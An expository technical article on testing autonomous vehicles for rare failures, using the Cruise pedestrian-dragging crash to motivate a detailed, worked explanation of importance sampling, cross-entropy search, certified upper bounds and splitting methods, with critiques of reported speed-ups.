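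The car moved the second time because Cruise had designed its software to pull the car out of traffic after many kinds of collision. After other kinds, the software kept the car where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found that the car had misjudged its own location and failed to detect the location of the woman, who survived.

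Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it had already begun dragging the woman. The dragging ended because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to a stop. Koopman notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

A simulator that ends each run at first contact would have recorded this as one collision, the same result as if the car had stayed where it was. To see the difference, the tester has to let the run continue, or start new runs at the moment of impact with a person in front of or under the car. The second method takes much less computation because it doesn't have to simulate all the driving before a first collision.

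Cruise had little chance of finding the fault through road driving before the accident. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drives five million miles has a 5 to 39 percent chance of having one.

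Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. If this fault caused a serious injury every time it recurred, it alone would produce between 5 and 48 percent as many serious-injury crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes.

Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" to justify keeping the fleet on the road. He was right that exposure was low, but exposure is only one of the three factors in the expected loss. Within a month, Cruise had paused driverless operations and recalled the software on all 950 vehicles.

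The decision to pull over involved the same trade-off. A stopped robotaxi blocks traffic, a small but frequent loss for which San Francisco had criticised Cruise heavily. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. Moving the car prevents that loss after many minor collisions, but in a few cases it can do terrible harm. The federal safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), noted in its recall notice that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after a detected collision. This seems right, because a short delay does little harm and protects against danger in many post-collision situations, including ones nobody has simulated.

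### Many rare hazards can add up to a large risk

Fixing the fault that made the vehicle drag the pedestrian removes one failure mode, but how much safer that makes the fleet depends on how many others remain. Koopman raised this problem in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and illustrated it with two imaginary vehicles in slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). Each vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and completes a billion miles of testing.

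| | Few hazards | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Each kind about 10 times | About 1% of the kinds |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | With luck, none remain | 1.01 million |

Both vehicles start with the same surprise rate, and each produces about a thousand surprises during the test. The engineers can find and repair all the causes for the first vehicle, but for the second they work through about a thousand different problems and improve the rate by 1 percent. Koopman calls the second vehicle's distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that each hazard is too rare to worry about individually, but together they make up nearly all the risk.

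When applying the allocation rule, a tester should spread the runs in the rare group over as many different kinds of scenario as possible. A failure probability of 0.2 in that group could mean that the vehicle fails one time in five in every kind, or that it always fails in one fifth of the kinds and never in the rest. In the second case, 8,000 runs of the same scenario would give a failure rate of either 0 or 100 percent, when the rate for the group is 20 percent. Spreading the runs doesn't help with kinds that are missing from the simulator, so the estimated loss covers only the hazards that someone thought to include.

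Whether real traffic resembles the second column is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. How often surprises repeat provides some evidence. If most new surprises resemble old ones, the list of hazards is probably short, but a long series of different surprises suggests that many more have yet to be seen.

One repair can sometimes handle many surprises. A vehicle that brakes for any solid object in its path can handle a sofa, a fallen tree and a stray horse without having met any of them. The Cruise car had lost track of the pedestrian but still braked, though too late, because it detected that something was occupying the space ahead. General responses like this can reduce thousands of hazards to a few failure modes. However, the example assumes that every repair works, and Koopman cites a 2026 news report about a school district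 that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Koopman thinks that robotaxis are "easily a decade away" from handling enough edge cases, if they ever do, and that companies depend on remote staff to compensate. Waymo's record suggests this is too pessimistic about the service as a whole when it comes to serious injuries. With help from remote staff, its cars have had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Rare hazards would have to be far more harmful than they have been so far to cancel that advantage. Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to support the same conclusion about deaths, so his argument is still a serious one there.

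### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not focus primarily on rare scenarios. They cite a study showing that over 90 percent of autonomous-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They also argue that modern driving software can fail unpredictably, so it may crash during routine driving too.

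The study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), does not include the 90 percent figure in its text. The closest numbers are the roughly 5 percent of crashes that took place near work zones or earlier traffic incidents and the 1.8 percent due to inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93 percent, which may be where the claim comes from. But weather is a separate category, and 11 percent of the crashes happened in rain. If rain counts as unusual, the ordinary share could be as low as 82 percent.

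Many of the 2,100 crashes are also weak evidence about driverless software. In 1,001 of them, the vehicle had only Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise constantly. The other 1,099 involved Level 4 vehicles, but sometimes a person was driving. When a Level 4 vehicle ran into the back of a human-driven car, it was in manual mode 72 percent of the time. In 79 percent of the rear-end crashes between the two types, the human-driven car hit the Level 4 vehicle.

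More importantly, the share of crashes that happen in a given condition does not measure the risk per mile in that condition. Abdel-Aty and Ding compare crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones, but do not calculate how often either kind of vehicle crashes per mile in each condition. Suppose automated vehicles drive 1 percent of their miles near work zones and earlier incidents. If 5 percent of their crashes happen there, those miles are about five times as risky as the others, even though 95 percent of the crashes happen elsewhere.

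The number of crashes also doesn't show how much harm they did. In 94 percent of the crashes in Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, nobody suffered more than a minor injury. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in older reports, from 2014 to 2017, and classed 60 percent of the crashes as low impacts, with a relative speed below 10 mph. If a serious crash does a thousand times the harm of a minor one, the other 6 percent of crashes in Abdel-Aty and Ding's data account for over 98 percent of the total harm.

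This doesn't refute the objection. If serious crashes are spread across conditions in the same way as minor ones, ordinary conditions account for most of the harm as well. The text of the study doesn't break down injuries by road condition, so we can't tell from it whether they are. "Ordinary" also describes the road, and a rare sequence of events can happen on an ordinary road. The Cruise accident would probably count as ordinary by road conditions alone, since Koopman found no mention of environmental factors among its contributing causes.

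The objection is most convincing as an argument for testing basic competence first, particularly in a system as immature as Autoware.Universe. Liu and colleagues do this with a "Driver Licensing Test" of 14 common scenarios, such as cut-ins and left turns, before estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic. Autoware.Universe failed the test, passing six scenarios according to the paper's abstract and eight according to its introduction. The 14 scenarios represent 71.5 percent of crashes in the kind of urban driving they studied. A vehicle could pass all 14 and still drag a pedestrian along the road, because that figure is again a share of crashes rather than of harm.

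## How can rare cases be over-sampled without distorting the estimated risk?

When scenarios fall into a few groups, the tester can correct for over-sampling by multiplying each group's failure rate by its real-world exposure. But cut-ins vary continuously in gap, speed and timing, and the tester may want to sample dangerous values of all three more often. Importance sampling applies the same correction to each run instead of each group.

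### Why the weighted average is correct

Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability of a scenario $\mathbf{x}$ under the nominal distribution and $g(\mathbf{x})$ its probability under the test distribution. Let $I(\mathbf{x})$ equal 1 if the system under test fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. The tester draws $N$ scenarios from $g$, runs them, and calculates

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\, I(\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{g(\mathbf{x})}.$$

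The importance weight $w$ is small for scenarios that the tester over-represents and large for those that the tester neglects. On average, the weights undo the tilt exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[wI] = \int \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{g(\mathbf{x})}\, I(\mathbf{x})\, g(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = \int I(\mathbf{x})\, p(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = P_{\text{fail}} .$$

The test distribution cancels out. The proof does not depend on how the vehicle works, so the method suits black-box systems. However, any error in the nominal distribution $p(\mathbf{x})$ carries over into the estimated risk.

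The cancellation also requires $g(\mathbf{x})$ to be greater than zero wherever a failure is possible. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) states this condition. If the tester never samples a scenario with a motorcycle, no weighting can add motorcycle crashes to the estimate. Since nobody knows beforehand where all the failures are, it is safest to give every scenario in the nominal distribution some chance of being sampled.

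A correct average is not enough, because a single test can still land far from it. The variance of the estimate, and the number of runs needed for a relative error $e$, are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_g[w^2 I] - P_{\text{fail}}^2}{N}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{e^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_g[w^2 I]}{P_{\text{fail}}^2} - 1\right).$$

If every weight is 1, this is the formula for plain random simulation. Because the formula squares the weights, one failure with a huge weight lowers the precision far more than many failures with small weights.

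In theory the tester can reduce the variance to zero with the test distribution

$$g^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\, I(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}} .$$

The ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, in their natural proportions to one another. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the exact failure probability. It can't be used directly because its formula includes $P_{\text{fail}}$, the unknown being estimated, but it is a useful target that the practical methods below all try to approximate.

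### A risk of one in a million, measured in 19,900 runs

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close, the vehicle crashes in 1 percent of those, and all other cut-ins are safe. The failure probability is then one in a million per cut-in. In simulation, the tester makes half of all cut-ins dangerously close.

| | Close cut-in | Any other cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
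| Test probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 0 |
| Expected crashes in 19,900 runs | 99.5 | 0 |

A run now ends in a crash with probability 0.005, so $\mathbb{E}_g[w^2 I]$ is $0.005 \times 0.0002^2$, or $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Dividing by the square of one in a million gives 200, and a relative error of 10 percent requires

$$N = \frac{200 - 1}{0.1^2} = 19{,}900$$

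runs, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. The estimate comes out right on average, since $99.5 \times 0.0002 / 19{,}900$ is one in a million. If the tester forgets the weights and reports the raw share of crashes, 0.5 percent, the vehicle appears 5,000 times as dangerous as it is.

The saving depends on the assumption that other cut-ins are safe. The test includes about 9,950 of them, and even if none of them ends in a crash, the rule of three allows a crash rate of up to 0.0003, which is 300 times the estimated total. A single crash among them would add 0.0001 to the estimate and raise it a hundredfold. The tester therefore needs another reason to believe that ordinary cut-ins are safe, such as a physical argument that the vehicle has plenty of room to brake.

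### When the tester neglects a failure mode

Now suppose the vehicle has another weakness that the tester doesn't know about. Sometimes a car cuts in far ahead and then brakes hard. This also happens once in 10,000 cut-ins and causes a crash 1 percent of the time, so the two weaknesses together give a true failure probability of two in a million. The tester has shifted the test distribution towards short gaps, so these distant cut-ins occur only once in ten million runs.

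In 19,900 runs, the chance of seeing even one crash of this kind is about 1 in 50,000. The tester will almost certainly see only the hundred or so crashes from close cut-ins, and will report a risk of one in a million, plus or minus 10 percent, when the true risk is two in a million. Ten times as many runs would shrink the error bar to about 3 percent, but the estimate would still be half the true risk.

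The proof above still holds, because the tester gives the hard-braking scenario some chance of appearing. Each crash of that kind has a weight of 1,000. One test in 50,000 includes such a crash, and its estimate jumps to 5 percent, about 25,000 times the true risk. Over an enormous number of tests, these rare, large overestimates balance the common underestimates. With this badly chosen test distribution, reaching a true relative error of 10 percent would take 25 billion runs, 500 times the 50 million that plain simulation would need.

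Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that the estimated risk can be too low without the usual diagnostics detecting it. The error bar is calculated from the spread of the observed results, so a failure mode that never appeared in the tests cannot widen it.

### How the cross-entropy method finds a test distribution

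Few testers know in advance which combinations of gaps and speeds are dangerous. The cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein proposed, searches in rounds for a good test distribution. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used it to test complete driving software in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018).

1. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the average gap and speed, and picks a starting point.
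2. The simulator runs a batch of scenarios from the current distribution and records a surrogate safety measure for each, here the shortest time to collision.
3. The tester treats the worst runs, say the worst 1 percent, as provisional failures, even if none of them was a real one. The cut-off becomes stricter from round to round until it reaches the real definition of failure.
4. The tester gives each provisional failure its importance weight and shifts $\theta$ towards the values that make the weighted failures most probable.
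5. The next batch comes from the new distribution, so its worst 1 percent are usually worse still. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The tester picks the best distribution found, draws a fresh sample from it, and calculates the weighted estimate with the real definition of failure.

In its simplest form, step 4 solves

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{s(\mathbf{x}_i) \le \gamma_k\}\,\log g_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i),$$

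where $s$ is the safety measure and $\gamma_k$ the cut-off in round $k$. This brings $g_\theta$ as close as the chosen family allows to the ideal distribution, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. O'Kelly and colleagues moved only part of the way in each round to keep the search stable. The weights matter here too. Without them, each round would favour whatever the previous round had over-represented, and the search could drift towards traffic that hardly ever occurs.

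Provisional failures give the tester something to fit the sampling distribution to before any real crash has occurred. If real crashes happen once in a million runs, a first batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) describes a version for lane changes that counts a run as a provisional crash if the gap or the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold.

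### The I-80 experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues placed the tested car among five simulated human drivers on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in recorded traffic from that road. The search could change each car's starting position, angle and speed, as well as 404 numbers inside the network that controlled the other drivers. They counted about 500 variables in total.

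Under the learned distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, the cars behind it drove 20 percent faster, and risky behaviour such as lane changes and hard braking increased. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. The choice of safety measure also affected which events appeared. The researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front or rear-end collisions and were common among the worst events.

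The gain was modest partly because the researchers let the search shift the average of each of the 404 network values by at most 0.01. They set this limit to keep the drivers realistic and because weights become numerically unstable when hundreds of variables contribute to them.

The gain is smaller still if the cost of the search counts. For a version of the driving software that used laser scans, the researchers estimated how often the time to collision fell to 0.14 seconds or less:

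| Method | Runs for the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

With equal numbers of runs, the cross-entropy estimate is clearly more precise. But the search for the sampling distribution had already taken 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If all 600,000 runs had been plain simulation, the standard error would have been about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The search is worthwhile when failures are much rarer than this, or when the tester can reuse the learned distribution for later software versions.

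For a version of the software that used camera images, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough. The researchers then compared 50,000 runs of the cross-entropy method with 50,000 runs of plain simulation at four thresholds. The cross-entropy estimate was lower at all four and more precise at three. At the 0.24-second threshold, it gave 190 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 31, while plain simulation gave 432, with a standard error of 90. The difference is about two and a half times the combined standard error. Because the four thresholds share the same runs, they amount to one comparison, and chance could explain the lower estimates. However, a search that neglected some of the failure modes would also produce this pattern.

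### Why another study reported a 20,000-fold gain

Zhao and colleagues reported that their method made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. They had recordings of 403,581 lane changes from cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used the 43 percent in which the gap was closing. They described each by the other car's speed, the gap, and the time to collision. They used the cross-entropy method to shift the distributions of the gap and the time to collision towards more dangerous values. The system under test was a simple model of adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, based on a 2011 Volvo.

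For conflicts, in which the tested car entered a zone close around the other car, importance sampling needed 364 runs and plain simulation needed 5,900, a 16-fold reduction. Zhao and colleagues report a 2,770-fold reduction because they compare miles instead of runs. Drivers in the recordings travelled 7.64 miles for every lane change of this kind, so 5,900 lane changes correspond to about 45,000 miles of natural driving. The 364 simulated lane changes covered only 16.4 miles, because each run began at the lane change and ended seconds later. Leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes accounts for a factor of about 170, and importance sampling for the remaining 16.

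The 364 runs also exclude the search, which took at least 1,000 more, and counting those reduces the gain to about four. Importance sampling helped more for crashes, which were roughly a thousand times rarer than conflicts. If crash runs covered about as much distance as conflict runs, importance sampling contributed a factor of around 70 to the reported 11,700.

| | Lane-change study | I-80 study |
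|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 2,000 to 20,000 | 2 to 20 |
| Unit of comparison | Miles of natural driving per simulated mile, at equal precision | Dangerous events per run, relative to plain simulation |
| System under test | Simple model of cruise control and emergency braking | Driving software with neural networks |
| Variables in a scenario | 3 | About 500 |

O'Kelly and colleagues also compared their method with real driving and reported a 10- to 300-fold gain per processor, because their simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time. Both this figure and the 20,000 are correct, but they include savings that any simulator provides. A tester choosing between sampling methods should compare how many runs each needs for the same precision, including the runs used in the search.

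### Safeguards against a missed failure mode

The simplest protection is to draw part of the sample from the nominal distribution. If $s(\mathbf{x})$ is the tilted distribution and $\alpha$ its share of the runs,

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \alpha\, s(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)\, p(\mathbf{x}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{g(\mathbf{x})} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

If half the runs are nominal, no weight can exceed 2, so the test never needs more than about twice as many runs as plain simulation, however badly the tester has chosen the tilt. In the first example, drawing only close cut-ins would have taken 9,900 runs, and keeping half the sample for everything else only doubles that number.

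Mixing doesn't reliably reveal the missed mode. If the tester in the hard-braking example draws half of the 19,900 runs from the nominal distribution, about one of them will be a distant cut-in with hard braking, and there is only a 1 percent chance that it ends in a crash. The estimate will usually still be half the true risk. Mixing does, however, reduce the number of runs needed for a correct answer from 25 billion to about 50 million, the same as for plain simulation.

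Testers can also check the *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When calculated for the failures alone, the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted failures that would provide the same information. A hundred crashes with a weight of 0.0002 each have an effective sample size of 100. If one hard-braking crash with a weight of 1,000 is added, the figure drops to almost exactly 1. A value this low is good evidence of a problem, because the estimate depends on a single run. But until that crash is sampled, the effective sample size stays at 100, so a high value is weak evidence that there is no problem.

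Stratified sampling, in which the tester fixes the number of runs in each group of scenarios, works better if the tester knows which groups to separate. With 4,950 close cut-ins and 4,950 distant ones with hard braking, each group would produce about 50 crashes, and the combined estimate would have a relative error of 10 percent after 9,900 runs instead of 25 billion. No formula can show that hard braking after a distant cut-in needs its own group, so the tester has to learn this from engineers, crash records or a separate search for failures.

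### Bounding the risk from above

A tester who has to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough may not need the exact risk. An upper bound is sufficient if it lies below the acceptable limit. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived one that holds for any finite number of runs. It relies on the cap that nominal draws put on the weights. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

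$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The middle term shrinks when the tilted distribution matches the failures well. The last term covers failures that the test may have missed, and it shrinks only with more runs, regardless of the results.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a cruise control and a quadrotor drone, both simulated. A learning program first mapped the region where failures seemed likely, and the tilted distribution drew from that region. The drone had to stay between heights of 0.92 and 1.5 metres after the first second. The learned region missed some of the drone's failures, but the nominal draws still covered them. After a million runs, the new bound on the failure probability was 1.38 percent. The usual bound from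 plain simulation was 1.43 percent, and the true value was about 1.37 percent.

Both systems failed about once in a hundred runs, far more often than a mature vehicle crashes. For the 19,900 cut-ins, if half were nominal, the bound at 95 percent confidence would be about 0.00087, some 870 times the estimate. The wide margin is fair because 19,900 runs are too few to rule out an unknown failure mode. But reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs, which would undo most of the reduction in runs from importance sampling.

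A tester can get a tighter bound by making an assumption about which scenarios are dangerous. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), or Deep-PrAE, assumes that making a scenario worse in every variable never turns a failure into a pass. If the vehicle handles a cut-in with a 12-metre gap and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, it must also handle all cut-ins with longer gaps and lower closing speeds. The tester can therefore use a first batch of runs to mark a whole region as safe. A neural network learns the boundary between safe and dangerous scenarios, and the tester moves that boundary outwards until the region marked as dangerous includes every scenario the runs have not shown to be safe.

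The tester then estimates the probability of the enlarged region, which is at least as high as the probability of the real failures inside it. Deep-PrAE centres the test distribution on the *dominating points*, the most probable scenarios in each part of the dangerous region, so that no part gets an enormous weight. This calculation assumes that the random variables follow a normal or similar distribution.

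The assumption about shape is plausible for gaps and closing speeds but can fail for complex software. A vehicle might brake at once for a car 8 metres ahead, yet misjudge one at 15 metres because a different part of the software handles it. The Deep-PrAE paper shows that even when the assumption holds, the older cross-entropy method can underestimate the risk without warning.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) compares this bound with Deep IS. Deep IS uses the learned boundary without enlarging it, so it estimates the risk itself. In one experiment, an automated car had one vehicle cutting in ahead and another following behind. In the other, random noise in images caused a program to misread traffic signs. The table gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 20 percent in the cut-in experiment and 10 percent in the traffic-sign experiment. It also gives each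 result as a multiple of a reference value from plain simulation.

| Method | Cut-in: runs | Cut-in: result | Signs: runs | Signs: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Deep-PrAE bound, repeated training | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

The bounds need the fewest runs partly because they are so high. A margin of error of 20 percent is easier to achieve when it is 20 percent of a number five times too large. The bounds suit a vehicle whose risk is comfortably below the acceptable limit, but a bound 5 or 14 times the true value is useless for deciding which of two similar software versions is safer. Arief, one of Deep-PrAE's developers, acknowledges this in a 2025 presentation, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling +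 Deep Learning*. He adds that the bound becomes looser with more variables and that it may be hard to guarantee that the enlarged region covers every failure.

Deep IS looks better in both experiments, but the result for traffic signs deserves caution. Plain simulation found one misread sign in 100,000 images, so a reference value from a million images would rest on about ten failures, too few to confirm agreement to within 2 percent. The researchers also stopped looking for dominating points after finding 100 in 72 hours, although they knew there were many more, so they could have missed a failure mode.

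### A comparison in which the right answer was known

Researchers can rarely check a sampling method's estimates against the true values, because computing those values takes too many simulation runs. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, made this check possible by choosing a problem small enough to simulate completely. They started from 44 real rear-end crashes on Swedish roads with speed limits of at least 70 km/h. They replaced the rear driver's braking with a model of a driver who looks away from the road for up to 6.6 seconds and then brakes with varying force.

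Each crash had 1,005 combinations of glance and braking. The researchers simulated all of them with and without an automatic emergency braking system, 88,440 runs in total, so they knew exactly how much the system helped. They then used each sampling method to select a small part of the runs, repeated this 200 times, and measured how far the estimates were from the true value.

They compared three ways of choosing runs. *Density sampling* draws combinations in proportion to how often they occur. *Severity sampling* favours combinations likely to cause the worst crashes, using a formula fixed in advance. *Active sampling* trains a model on the results so far and uses it to update the sampling probabilities after every batch, typically of ten runs.

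Without additional techniques, active sampling was the most accurate of the three methods, except in small samples, where all three performed about equally. Its advantage over severity sampling disappeared when the researchers added either of two simple techniques. The first was stratification, which reserved a share of the runs for each of the 44 crashes. The second was a set of logical rules for skipping runs with a predictable result. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds still stops in time, a driver who looks away for only one second and brakes at least as hard will too. After 6,000 simulations, these rules had reduced the error of active sampling by 32 to 89 percent, depending on the outcome measured.

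The rules make the same kind of assumption as Deep-PrAE, that worse conditions never lead to a better result. This assumption is easy to defend here because there are only two variables and the driver model is simple. For such problems, a tester can get most of the benefit from a fixed formula and some knowledge of physics, without a learning program. Larger batches made active sampling less efficient, slightly at 132 runs and more noticeably at 440, but they finish sooner on parallel computers. The best batch size therefore depends on whether the number of runs or the time is more limited.

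The ranking may not carry over to rare catastrophic scenarios. Without emergency braking, 38.5 percent of simulated runs ended in a crash, so every method had plenty of failures to learn from. Yang and colleagues suggest other tools for finding extreme cases. An active sampler has nothing to learn from if its first batches contain no failures. In this study it fell back on density sampling in that case, which at one failure in a million is little better than waiting for a failure to turn up by chance.

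## What works when a failure needs a long chain of events?

Each simulated crash in the Swedish study depended on two things: how long the driver looked away and how hard the driver braked. Many crashes take longer to develop. For example, a lorry slows down, the car behind it changes lanes, and a third driver speeds up and closes the remaining gap. The automated vehicle can then no longer escape, although it could have at any earlier point. To produce such a chain, the tester has to simulate several road users for minutes at a time. Importance sampling becomes unreliable when it has to correct for hundreds of their decisions.

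### Why importance weights become unstable on long drives

Let $s_k$ be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at step $k$, and $u_k$ what the other road users do next. The importance weight of a whole run is a product with one factor per step, as Liu and colleagues write it for their simulated traffic:

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{g(u_k \mid s_k)} .$$

Every action whose probability the tester has changed contributes a factor, even if it has nothing to do with the crash.

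Suppose five cars surround the tested vehicle, and each has a 1 percent chance of braking hard in any given second. The tester doubles this to 2 percent to provoke more crashes. Each hard brake now multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each second in which a car doesn't brake hard multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Nearly all of these decisions have no influence on whether the tested vehicle crashes. But the variance depends on the squared weight, and the average squared factor is

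$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.02} + \frac{0.99^2}{0.98} \approx 1.0051 ,$$

so each irrelevant decision raises the number of runs needed by about half a percent. Over a long drive, this compounds.

| Length of run | Decisions | Increase in runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 | 1.3 times |
| 1 minute | 300 | 4.6 times |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 4.3 million times |

A typical ten-minute run contains 60 hard brakes and has a weight of 0.000008. A run with only 30, the number expected at the natural rate, has a weight of almost 12,000, but fewer than one run in 50,000 has so few. Until a crash occurs in such a run, the estimated risk is far too low. When one does, it outweighs all the other crashes combined. O'Kelly and colleagues limited their search on Interstate 80 partly to guard against this.

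### Splitting a rare crash into likelier steps

In *splitting*, the tester abandons the runs that stay safe and repeats the ones that come close to failure. All road users keep their natural behaviour, so the method doesn't need importance weights. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) lists multi-level splitting, importance splitting and subset simulation among the method's names.

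1. The tester chooses a danger measure, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and a series of levels that every run must pass before a collision.
2. The simulator starts 1,000 runs. Whenever one reaches the first level, the simulator saves its complete state at that moment.
3. The tester discards the runs that never got there and copies the saved states until there are 1,000 again.
4. Each copy continues from its saved state with new random events, so copies of the same run can develop differently.
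5. The tester repeats this at each level until the last one, which is the collision itself.

The failure probability is the product of the chances of getting from each level to the next. With $L_k$ for reaching level $k$ and $L_0$ for the start,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(L_k \mid L_{k-1}) .$$

In an idealised case with six levels, one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, but the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. If the levels are independent, their squared relative errors add up:

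$$e^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{1-p_k}{p_k N} = 6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 0.054 .$$

The relative error is therefore about 23 percent after 6,000 runs. Plain simulation would need 18.5 million runs for the same precision, all full length, while most of the 6,000 start partway through. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a risk of one in a billion, splitting needs nine levels and 13,500 runs, while plain simulation needs 18.5 billion runs.

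The simulator must save and restore the driving software as well as the traffic, including what the software remembers about the vehicles it has been tracking. Some randomness must also remain after the restart, because if chance affects only the starting positions, every copy will repeat the original run. Subset simulation, which engineers developed for structures, avoids this problem by making small random changes to the inputs of runs that reached the current level and keeping only the changed versions that still reach it.

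### When the danger measure misleads or the copies are too alike

Suppose the danger measure is the gap to the car ahead, and the tested vehicle has trouble with pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. Until the pedestrian appears, a run heading for this crash looks as safe as any other, so the tester discards it at the first level. The 6,000 runs then produce a precise-looking estimate that covers rear-end collisions but almost certainly omits pedestrian crashes. The same problem occurs in importance sampling when a failure mode is neglected, and in both cases the error bar doesn't reflect the omission.

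Even with a good danger measure, the copies can still resemble each other. In the idealised example, about a hundred runs end in a collision, but they descend from only about 30 of the original thousand. That calculation assumes that what happens after each restart is pure chance. If something fixed at the start, such as a lorry blocking the view, makes a run much more likely to end in a collision, all its copies are more likely to end in one too. Most of the collisions then descend from a few original runs, and they provide much less information than the same number of independent collisions would.

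Zaker and colleagues also used six levels. In their scenario, two automated cars on a three-lane highway move from the outer lanes into the same free space in the middle. One car can notice the other when they are close enough, and it returns to its own lane if the time to collision is 10 seconds or less. The researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car. The smallest fits tightly around the car, and the largest is twice that size. The cars reach a level when their ellipses for that level overlap.

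The researchers gradually enlarged the area in which the car could notice the other. For the two smallest areas, splitting gave collision probabilities of 190 and 86 in a million, close to plain simulation's 180 and 79. For the three larger areas, plain simulation found no collisions, while splitting gave probabilities of 7.6, 2.9 and 0.54 in a million. Enlarging the area's dimensions by 10 percent had reduced the estimated risk about 350-fold, which an engineer using only plain simulation could not have measured. However, no independent method confirmed the three lowest figures, and equations with random disturbances modelled the cars in place of complete driving software.

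### Four traffic rules in a four-second lane change

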